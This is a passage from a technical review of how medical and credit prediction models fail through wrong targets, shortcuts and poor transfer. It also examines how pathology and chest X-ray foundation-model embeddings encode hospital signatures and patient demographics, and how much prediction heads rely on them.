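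These models estimated how likely a patient was to die after the care that such patients usually received, but to decide whom to admit, the hospital needed to know how likely a patient was to die if sent home. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die after intensive care, that 25% would die at home, and that 11% of all patients die. A model that predicts 5% for the asthmatic patients is perfectly calibrated, but a hospital that followed it would send them home first. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) notes that a pneumonia model with these patterns is good for a health insurer, which cares about outcomes under usual treatment, but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

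The researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned the asthma rule because the rule-based method had, but nobody found the rule inside the network. Logistic regression had learned it too, so opacity didn't cause the problem. The researchers could correct the regression by changing one weight, and they could have repaired the network as well, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because it was opaque and they couldn't tell what else was wrong with it. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, for instance, the network might have recommended sending them home.

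People can miss such problems in a readable model too. Caruana and colleagues reanalysed data on 14,199 patients with 46 named variables. They fitted a generalised additive model, which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results, and also included ten pairs of variables. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The model again rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also get earlier and more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule-based method of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed those patterns at the time.

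The best-known case of racial bias in medical prediction also came from choosing the wrong outcome to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted each patient's costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. But Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally ill white patients. If one patient costs $10,000 a year and an equally ill one costs $6,000 because she rarely sees a doctor, even a perfect prediction of cost ranks the second patient lower. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The paper estimates that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help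 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, which doesn't require seeing how the scores are calculated. A hospital that compared the scores with later costs might have found nothing wrong. For a buyer, knowing that this algorithm predicts cost is more useful than having a complete list of its parameters. Neither case involved a foundation model.

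### Chest X-rays that gave away their source

The X-ray models failed because of shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but not where the model is later used. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained to detect pneumonia. Their data were 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The researchers fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

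Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%). Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled them also applied the pneumonia label more liberally. A network trained on both collections reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on new images from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone.

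A little arithmetic explains how the combined figure can be higher than both of its parts. Of all pneumonia images in the two collections, 91.5% came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20.1% of the images without pneumonia. Suppose a model ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and otherwise guesses. Its AUROC is

(1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 ≈ 0.857

although it ignores the lungs entirely. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images. Their network had no trouble finding out which hospital an image came from. A version trained for that purpose was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right were an especially strong clue. But cropping them out would not have helped much, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital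 with at least 95% certainty.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROCs were 0.899 and 0.641. The shortcut clearly inflated the internal result. It probably also made the network worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

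Networks trained on a single hospital's images did significantly worse on each other's hospitals than on their own, but not on images from Indiana. Their predicted probabilities were much less reliable on other hospitals' images than their rankings were. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, the published version of the study, reports calibration slopes, which should be close to 1, ranging from 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH images to 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai images.

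Training and using a model at the same hospital does not remove the danger either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

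During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research teams trained X-ray detectors on data in which all positive images came from one source and all negative ones from another. This encouraged shortcuts, because a detector could predict the label perfectly by telling the sources apart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector from 408 positive images, which others had collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. It lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain. They then trained on the Valencia images, whose positives and negatives came from one region and one research team, but performance still fell sharply on images from elsewhere.

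To find the cause of the problem revealed by this external test, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps often highlighted left-right markers, image edges and the position of the shoulders. To test the effect of the markers, the team moved one from a positive image to a negative one. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only about four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

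DeGrave and colleagues conclude that such methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use, because external tests can also miss shortcuts. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex at any hospital, so if more men than women have COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, it can score well without detecting the disease. Zech and colleagues mention a similar problem with collapsed lungs. X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the drain used to treat them, so a network that detects drains could score well at every hospital and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet. These are strong reasons not to rely on external tests alone. Still, the most convincing evidence about the markers came from editing the images, which works on any model that accepts an input and returns a score. The saliency maps helped mainly by suggesting what to edit.

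More careful data collection can prevent some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

### A sepsis alert at an outside hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells patient-record software, offers a sepsis alert that hundreds of US hospitals have used. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the alert on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUROC of 0.63,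 well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At the hospital's threshold, the alert caught 33% of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. This works out to about 840 cases caught, 1,700 missed and 6,100 false alarms.

Part of the gap comes from measuring a different outcome, not from the change of hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Results also varied a great deal between outside hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across more than 900,000 patients, and chance explains almost none of the variation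 between studies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in external tests have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing, to 0.83.

Like COMPAS, the alert was opaque only because its owner kept it secret. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a penalised regression with fixed coefficients. The second version, from November 2022, is an ensemble of decision trees, which is harder to interpret. Hospitals train it on their own patients' data, using a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, it reached AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four US health systems, though it still raised many false alarms and its performance varied between institutions. The less interpretable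 model got better results, but Epic changed the type of model, the training data and the definition of sepsis at once, so nobody can say which change helped most.

### The Apple Card

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed a "black box" algorithm, and a customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

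The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), however, found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through neutral-looking rules that disadvantage women. In data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could also name the factors behind its decision for every person who had complained to the regulator, such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

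The bank communicated poorly with customers. US law required it to give reasons when it refused credit but not when it granted a low limit, and cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal. The regulator thought a better appeals process would have prevented much of the confusion. The case is therefore a poor example of a credit decision that nobody can explain, since the bank could explain its decisions but hadn't explained them to the people affected.

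The report also doesn't show that the credit limits were fair in every sense, because comparing women and men with equivalent credit characteristics can't detect unfairness in the characteristics themselves. The regulator warns that credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination. Medical costs posed a similar problem, because accurate predictions of them reproduced unequal access to care.

### What carries over to frozen embeddings

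External validation is the obvious safeguard for a pipeline that nobody can read, but it would have caught only some of these failures.

| Case | Model | Main cause | Would the same test at another institution expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and pneumonia | Neural network, readable rules, logistic regression | Wrong target | Not if that hospital also treats asthmatic patients intensively |
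| Pneumonia X-rays | Image network, pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned | Shortcut | Yes, and it did |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Image network, pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned | Shortcut | Only shortcuts that fail at the other hospital |
| Extra help for patients | Commercial predictor of cost | Wrong target | Not if the test also measures cost |
| Epic sepsis alert, first version | Penalised regression | Poor transfer, partly wrong target | Yes, and it did |
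| Apple Card | Credit model with named factors | Missing explanation | No, because the failure was in customer service |

The problem of the wrong target remains. A head learns from the labels the user supplies, so one trained on costs will rank patients by cost whichever encoder produced the features. Repairs are more limited, however. The hospital can still retrain without asthmatic patients, although it must then assess them some other way, but it cannot change the weight on asthma because an embedding has no such weight. Deleting asthma from the record before it reaches the encoder may not be enough either, since a prescription for an inhaler could reveal it. An easy precaution, which happened by accident in the 1990s, is to train a readable model on named variables from the same patients. If that model finds a strange pattern, the head may well have learned the same one. The chest pain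 example shows that a clean result would not prove that the head is safe.

DeGrave and colleagues also provide direct evidence about shortcuts from one frozen embedding. They froze a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained a logistic regression on the 1,024 numbers it produced for each X-ray. This simple head did not narrow the gap between internal and external performance. Freezing the encoder does not prevent shortcuts, because the head gives weight to whatever separates the labels. If one direction in the embedding reflects the source of the image and another the state of the lungs, and the source matches the label perfectly in training, the head can fit the labels best by relying mostly on the source. However, this encoder was pretrained on ordinary photographs and tested with nearly the worst possible training data. Encoders pretrained on medical images have to be tested separately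 to measure how strongly they reflect the hospital and how much heads rely on it.

The sepsis alert's score of 0.63 does not measure how well any embedding transfers. A frozen encoder has one advantage over the alert, because a hospital can train its own head on local patients, as the Toronto and Boston hospitals did with Stanford's patient-record model. If a supplier ships the encoder with a finished head, the hospital is in the same position as Epic's early customers and needs to test the scores locally before using them.

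Embeddings could make credit decisions harder to explain than they were in the Goldman Sachs case. Goldman Sachs could answer the regulator because its factors had names. A lender whose prediction head uses only an embedding of payment histories would have to trace the score back to particular payments, and would then need evidence that the tracing was correct. Revolut's credit results for PRAGMA come from tests, not decisions on real applications, so they don't document a refusal that the company couldn't explain.

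## What an embedding contains and what a prediction uses

DeGrave and colleagues found that freezing an encoder pretrained on photographs does not prevent shortcuts. Other researchers have since tested many encoders pretrained on medical images to find out what their embeddings reveal about hospitals and patients, and how much of that information prediction heads use.

### Readable, used or unequal

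Three measurements are easy to confuse. A diagnostic probe tests whether an attribute such as sex can be recovered from the embedding. Dependence measures how much the head's predictions rely on that attribute. A performance gap measures how much the head's performance differs between groups of patients.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one that is 1 for women and 0 for men, and another that reflects the state of the lungs. A head with weights (0, 1) ignores sex, although a probe could read sex from the embedding without error. This head may still work worse for women. If the disease raises the lung number by 1.5 standard deviations in men but by only 1 in women, perhaps because breast tissue obscures part of the lungs, the AUROC is about 0.86 for men and 0.76 for women (assuming normal distributions with equal spread).

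A head with weights (0.5, 1) uses sex, since it adds 0.5 to every woman's score. This doesn't change the order of women's scores, so the AUROC among women stays the same. The effect only appears when a doctor applies one threshold to everybody. More women, including healthy ones, will then score above it than would without the added 0.5. Comparing the AUROC of women and men would miss this, which matters for the studies of race below.

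### Why encoders record the hospital

Hospitals prepare, stain and scan tissue differently, and the traces this leaves in an image form a medical-centre signature. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) shows examples from Camelyon, a public collection of lymph-node slides, in which tissue from Utrecht is much more purple than tissue from Nijmegen.

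Self-supervised pretraining does not push an encoder to discard such traces, and it somewhat encourages keeping them. When an encoder is trained to fill in hidden parts of a tile, recording the tile's shade helps, because the hidden part of a purple tile is almost certainly purple too. Many pathology encoders are trained with DINOv2, which also trains the network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Crops of one tile share their stain and scanner, so recording these makes the outputs easier to match. Developers can randomly alter the colours of each crop to make colour less useful for matching, but this only works for the traces they think of altering.

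Part of the signature may also reflect real biology. A specialist cancer centre treats more advanced tumours than a local hospital does, so even an encoder that recorded only tissue would give some hint of where a slide came from.

### How strong the signature is

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten encoders on 2,000 tiles of five cancer types from five centres. Logistic-regression probes predicted the correct centre for 93% to 99% of tiles, depending on the encoder, but the correct cancer type for only 69% to 83%. Some tiles may not contain enough tissue detail to identify the cancer type.

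They also introduced the Robustness Index, which compares how much cancer type and centre affect which embeddings are close together. For every tile, it counts how many of the 50 nearest neighbours share the tile's cancer type and how many share its centre. The index is the first total divided by the second, so a value above 1 means that neighbours share a cancer type more often than a centre. Only one encoder, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with a value of 1.2.

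Kömen, de Jong and colleagues later built a public benchmark called PathoROB, described in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), and changed the index. The two versions have different scales. Across all tiles, let a be the number of neighbours that share both class and centre, b the number that share only the class, and c the number that share only the centre. Then

original index = (a + b) / (a + c)

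PathoROB index = b / (b + c)

The PathoROB version, which runs from 0 to 1, leaves out neighbours that share both, because they could be close for either reason. With a = 30, b = 5 and c = 10, the original index is 0.875 and the PathoROB index is 0.33. If the two indices used the same neighbours, the original would exceed 1 exactly when the PathoROB version exceeded 0.5. In practice they use different numbers of neighbours, and the PathoROB version also excludes tiles from the same slide. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites an earlier version of the PathoROB work as finding values from 0.463 to 0.877 across 20 encoders.

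Grisi and colleagues point out that the PathoROB index can depend on few tiles. On Camelyon, it used each tile's 11 nearest neighbours, and for most tiles all 11 had the same class and centre as the tile itself. So only 10% to 46% of tiles contributed to the score, and these tiles varied between encoders.

Their alternative is the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin, or CRoMa, which gives every tile a score. For each tile, it finds the five nearest tiles with the same class from another centre, at a mean distance d_match. It also finds the five nearest tiles with a different class from the same centre, at a mean distance d_distract. The margin is

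(d_distract − d_match) / (d_distract + d_match)

The margin lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means that the centre affects the distances more than the biology does. For example, distances of 0.30 and 0.20 give a margin of (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.2.

Grisi and colleagues computed this margin for 20 pathology encoders on 20,400 Camelyon tiles from two centres, half with tumour and half without. They also used a nearest-neighbour probe to predict tumour and centre from the embeddings. Its balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) was 0.93 to 0.99 for tumour and 0.91 to 1.00 for centre, so all the encoders' embeddings contain information about both. The median margin, however, ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, and was positive for 13 encoders and negative for seven.

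The table below shows the six encoders whose original index de Jong and colleagues report in their text. The figures in the first column come from different tiles than those in the other columns.

| Encoder | Original index, five cancer types | PathoROB index, Camelyon | Median CRoMa, Camelyon | Tiles with a margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.751 | 0.16 | 22.1% |
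| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.009 | −0.20 | 90.5% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |

For all 20 encoders, even the best, the average margin among the worst tenth of tiles was negative. It was −0.11 for Virchow2 and −0.20 for CONCH, though both have the same median margin. This average was also negative for every encoder on two further tile collections, where medians were generally higher (up to 0.58). The ranking of encoders was similar on all three collections.

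As a control, Grisi and colleagues included DINOv2-B, which had been pretrained only on ordinary photographs. Its median margin of 0.05 was higher than that of 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, which fits the idea that pathology pretraining itself causes encoders to record stains and scanners. However, DINOv2-B was worse at recognising tumours than every pathology encoder.

Developers already use the margin as a target. *Nanopath* (2026), an open competition for small pathology encoders, replaced the PathoROB index with CRoMa in its scoring. Like both indices, the margin can detect a signature only if someone has labelled it. A user who doesn't know that half the slides went through a faulty scanner cannot compute a margin for that scanner.

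### When hospital and diagnosis coincide

A head has a reason to use the signature when the hospital helps predict the label in its training data. In the extreme case, hospital A supplies 200 slides that all show cancer, and hospital B supplies 200 that are all benign. Suppose each embedding has two numbers. One is +1 for cancer and −1 for benign tissue. The other is the signature, +2 for hospital A and −2 for hospital B. All cancer slides in the training data are then at (1, 2) and all benign ones at (−1, −2). A logistic regression with an L2 penalty separates these two points most cheaply with weights in the direction (1, 2), so that, up to a constant factor,

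score = 1 × tissue + 2 × signature

Cancer from A scores 1 + 4 = 5 and benign tissue from B scores −5, so the head makes no mistakes on new slides that follow the same pattern. But cancer from B scores 1 − 4 = −3 and benign tissue from A scores −1 + 4 = 3, so the head gets both wrong. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, the head is right half the time, no better than chance.

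With a weaker signature of ±0.5, the weights point in the direction (1, 0.5). Cancer from B then scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is correct. The result depends on the size of the signature relative to the biological difference, which CRoMa measures. With straight-line distance, the margin in this example is (2 − 4) / (2 + 4) = −0.33 for the strong signature and (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) = 0.33 for the weak one. If the training data instead contained 100 slides of each combination, the hospital would not predict the diagnosis, and the head would give the signature no weight, however strong it was.

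Real embeddings are noisier, so Grisi and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy using PathoROB's procedure. They trained heads on sets of the same size in which the link between hospital and diagnosis grew in steps from none (V = 0) to complete (V = 1). With 400 slides and V = 0.5, for example, hospital A supplies 150 cancer slides and 50 benign ones, and hospital B the reverse. They tested each head on balanced data and expressed the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance at V = 0. On this scale, a fall from 0.95 to 0.792 is a loss of 35%, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 is a loss of 100%.

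For prostate biopsies from two centres, they tested four encoders that produce one embedding for a whole slide. Averaged over the range from V = 0 to V = 1, the heads lost the following share of their above-chance accuracy:

| Slide encoder | Loss on slides from the two training centres | Loss on slides from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Prov-GigaPath | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| TITAN | 18.9% | 12.6% |
| PRISM | 7.8% | 8.3% |
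| MOOZY | 6.5% | gain of 4.8% |

These figures are averages over the whole range, so the loss is probably larger when hospital and diagnosis coincide completely. The results on slides from other hospitals are harder to interpret because they also reflect how well the head generalizes to an unfamiliar hospital.

Among the 20 tile encoders, those with higher median margins lost less. The rank correlation on the three collections was 0.88 to 0.93 when the test tiles came from the training centres, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from other centres. The margin therefore gives users a fairly good but inexact warning before they train any head. For example, MOOZY had a slightly negative median margin and still lost less than PRISM, whose median was 0.26.

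De Jong and colleagues found signs of the same problem without deliberately linking centre to label. They classified tiles by the most common label among the nearest training tiles, then looked at which neighbours had caused the mistakes. All five centres had supplied tiles for the two cancers they examined, breast and colon, so by chance 20% of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the tile being classified. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre. Logistic regression also tended to fail on the tiles where the nearest-neighbour method made these mistakes.

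However, a signature in the embedding does not always go with worse performance. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven encoders on nine prostate slides from nine patients at a single hospital. A probe identified which slide a tile came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, against 11% by chance. HistoEncoder had the strongest slide signature and also graded tumours on unseen slides best, with 60% accuracy. Virchow2 had one of the weakest signatures and reached only 47%. HistoEncoder was trained specifically on prostate tissue, and its embeddings may contain more information of all kinds, including what matters for grading. Nine slides are too few to generalise from, but they show that choosing the encoder with the weakest signature can lead to worse predictions.

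Differences in staining can also make a head less accurate even if it never learned a shortcut. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) trained linear heads on frozen encoders and searched, within set limits, for the change to each image that would worsen the prediction most. Averaged over weak and strong changes, the AUROC was roughly 0.6 to 0.75 for changes of stain and colour, compared with 0.8 to 1.0 for changes such as blur, rotation and cropping. These are worst cases, and ordinary differences in staining between laboratories are unlikely to be as harmful.

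### Repairs for the hospital signature

The simplest fix is to choose training cases so that the hospital doesn't predict the diagnosis. This doesn't require changing the encoder, but it may mean discarding many slides, and it is impossible when only one hospital treats the disease.

Stain normalisation changes the colours of each image to match a reference before the encoder processes it. Batch correction works on the embeddings instead. In its simplest form, it subtracts each hospital's average embedding from all of that hospital's embeddings. This can remove the diagnosis along with the signature. In the example with the strong signature, the average for hospital A is (1, 2), and subtracting it from A's training slides leaves (0, 0). B's slides also become (0, 0). Batch correction works best when the hospitals have similar patients, which is also when the signature is least useful to a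 head for predicting the diagnosis.

De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the signature from finished embeddings without bias, because patients differ between centres and the two kinds of information probably overlap. The PathoROB results support this doubt. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, Kömen and colleagues found that performance still dropped across medical centres after they combined stain normalisation with batch correction.

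Other repairs change the encoder. One is distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. H0-mini, distilled from H-optimus-0, has a median CRoMa of 0.17 on Camelyon, compared with 0.05 for the original.

The largest reported gains come from fine-tuning. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) trained ten existing encoders further to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average PathoROB index over three collections rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and it rose for every encoder. These are five of the ten:

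| Encoder | Average index before | Average index after | Camelyon before | Camelyon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 0.011 | 0.244 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 | 0.382 | 0.872 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.799 | 0.935 |

None of the Camelyon centres had supplied images for the fine-tuning, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar hospitals. Fine-tuning didn't seem to reduce accuracy either, since the average score on a benchmark of 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. These results are encouraging, but they come from Waiv, a company that publishes two of the improved encoders, so outsiders should repeat the work. Phikon's index also stayed low on Camelyon, so the method isn't enough for every encoder. A hospital that adopts a fine-tuned encoder also has to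 retrain and retest its heads, as it would after any change of encoder.

Researchers have also tried using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a longer list of features, to separate out the hospital-related features and mask them.

### Sex, race and illness in chest X-rays

Early evidence on patient characteristics showed both that they could be read from embeddings and that model performance differed between patient groups. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied a proprietary encoder that users could access only through an interface that returned embeddings. Its developers had pretrained it on photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. Glocker and colleagues trained three heads on its embeddings, using data from CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They compared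 these with an ordinary network fine-tuned on the same training images.

They first tested whether the embeddings differed by sex and race along their three main directions of variation, which also separated healthy from diseased patients. Of 12 comparisons, 10 showed a significant difference for the foundation model and 4 for the ordinary network. They then measured performance as the share of sick patients found minus the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, using the same threshold for everyone. For recognising X-rays with no abnormality, the heads did 6.8% to 7.8% worse for women than on average across groups. For fluid around the lungs, they did 10.7% to 11.6% worse for Black patients. The ordinary network had smaller gaps and performed better overall.

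These results are a good reason not to use those heads on patients. They don't show that the heads used sex or race, because group differences in the embedding and unequal performance can occur together without one causing the other. The ordinary network also had an advantage unrelated to demographics, since fine-tuning had adapted all of it to CheXpert's images.

*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined models trained on images together with text, such as CheXzero. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier study found these models encode demographics more strongly than board-certified radiologists do. This finding also concerns what can be read from an embedding. Kim and colleagues also measured what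 information prediction heads use.

Their data were 230,697 chest X-rays of 60,518 patients at one Boston hospital. They considered 24 attributes (age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 illnesses from hospital records) and ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. For the main analysis, they used six frozen encoders whose pretraining data did not include these X-rays. They measured dependence by residualisation, which removes from an embedding the part that can be linearly predicted from an attribute. For each attribute, encoder and finding, they proceeded as follows:

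1. Fit a linear regression that predicts each number in the embedding from the attribute.
2. Subtract the predicted part, leaving z̃ = z − ẑ(attribute).
3. Train a new logistic-regression head on z̃, with the same penalty as before.
4. Subtract the new head's AUROC from that of the original head.

For sex, the first two steps amount to subtracting the average embedding of all women from each woman's embedding, and the average embedding of all men from each man's. In a toy example, if the women's average is (1.0, 0.2), a woman's embedding of (1.3, 0.9) becomes (0.3, 0.7). Both groups then have the same average embedding, so any weighted sum of an embedding's numbers has the same average for women and men.

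| Attribute | Readable from the embedding (AUROC) | AUROC lost after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.0015 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.011 |
| Anaemia | 0.672 | 0.009 |

Sex was the most readable attribute but contributed almost nothing to the prediction. The largest contribution came from heart failure, which was much less readable. Age contributed 0.012, but Kim and colleagues measured its readability differently. Even the largest of these contributions was small, and removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together reduced performance by 0.026.

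The strength of an attribute's association with the finding in the patients' data was a better predictor of dependence. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio. If 40% of patients with heart failure have fluid in their lungs and 20% of other patients do, the odds are 0.4/0.6 and 0.2/0.8, and their ratio is about 2.7. The absolute value of the ratio's logarithm, which is zero when there is no association, explained 51% of the variation in dependence. The attribute's readability explained less than 1% more.

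This makes sense, because training gives weight to whatever helps predict the label. Heart failure causes fluid in the lungs, so a head that picks up signs of heart failure isn't necessarily taking a shortcut. The odds ratio explains only about half the variation, though. Race and age had nearly the same average association with the findings, but removing age reduced performance eight times as much. Kim and colleagues suggest that the association with race was concentrated in a few findings and mostly due to illnesses more common in one group.

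All six encoders ranked the attributes in almost the same order (rank correlations of 0.97 or higher), although they ranged from networks pretrained on photographs to one pretrained on chest X-rays. The patients and labels at this hospital seem to have mainly determined which attributes the heads depended on.

### The gap that removal did not close

Kim and colleagues also compared AUROC between White, Black, Asian and other patients, taking the difference between the highest and lowest group for each finding. This gap averaged 0.069 across nine encoders, including three whose pretraining data overlapped with the test data. For CheXzero the gap was 0.059, while removing race information lowered AUROC by only 0.0013.

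They then tried to close the gap by removing attributes, using the six encoders without overlap. Removing race narrowed the gap from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079, as did removing all three attributes. They conclude that the gap reflects differences between groups in how the findings appear and how common they are, rather than a direct path from race to the prediction.

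The removal test is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Removing race subtracts the same vector from every patient in a group. If the head's weights stay the same, every score in the group changes by the same amount, as with the head that adds 0.5 for women, and the AUROC within the group can't change. Only the retraining in step 3 could have changed the gap. We would therefore expect a change close to zero, like the one from 0.071 to 0.070, whether or not the original head used race. The loss of 0.0015 in overall AUROC is better evidence that race mattered little, because the overall figure also compares patients from different groups.

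The 0.069 gap is hard to interpret. Averaged over findings, the four groups had nearly equal AUROCs, between 0.752 and 0.767, so no group was consistently much worse off. The gap between the best and worst groups is also never negative, so chance alone makes it positive on average. If all four groups had the same true AUROC and each estimate had a standard error of 0.03, the expected gap would be about 0.06. Some of the reported gap is therefore probably noise, especially for small groups.

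The heads could still be unfair. When Kim and colleagues applied a single threshold to everyone, the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged differed by 0.14 to 0.17 between groups defined by age or race. Such gaps matter more to patients than differences in AUROC, so a future removal test should measure whether the gaps shrink.

The dependence results have other limits. All the main figures come from one hospital, where 60% of images were portable scans, mostly from intensive care and emergency admissions. A check on a second collection also found that removing race barely reduced performance and that the gap persisted, but that collection had no linked diagnosis codes, so the results for illnesses have not been repeated elsewhere. Software extracted the findings from radiologists' reports, and a patient counted as having heart failure if any admission recorded it, even one after the X-ray.

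The removal was also only linear, and a small neural network could still predict sex afterwards with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. This is possible because groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. For example, if a number is always close to 0 for women but is −1 or +1 equally often for men, both averages are about 0, but a probe that uses the distance from 0 can tell the groups apart. Kim and colleagues repeated the test for five attributes with a nonlinear removal method, and sex and race again came last, about five times lower than heart failure. But a neural-network head or a fine-tuned encoder could use information that this logistic regression didn't.

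### What a probe result justifies

An accurate probe shows that a head of the same kind could use the information. It doesn't show that an existing head uses it or that any group gets worse predictions. The information can also be present even when a linear probe is inaccurate, as the race results show.

Probes were more informative in the pathology experiments than in the X-ray study because the two made different comparisons. The pathology experiments compared 20 tile encoders on a single attribute, the centre, which the researchers had deliberately tied to the label. Across these encoders on Camelyon, the accuracy of the centre probe had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the median margin, and the margin in turn predicted the heads' losses. The X-ray study compared 24 attributes whose ties to the labels varied widely, and readability was only weakly related to dependence.

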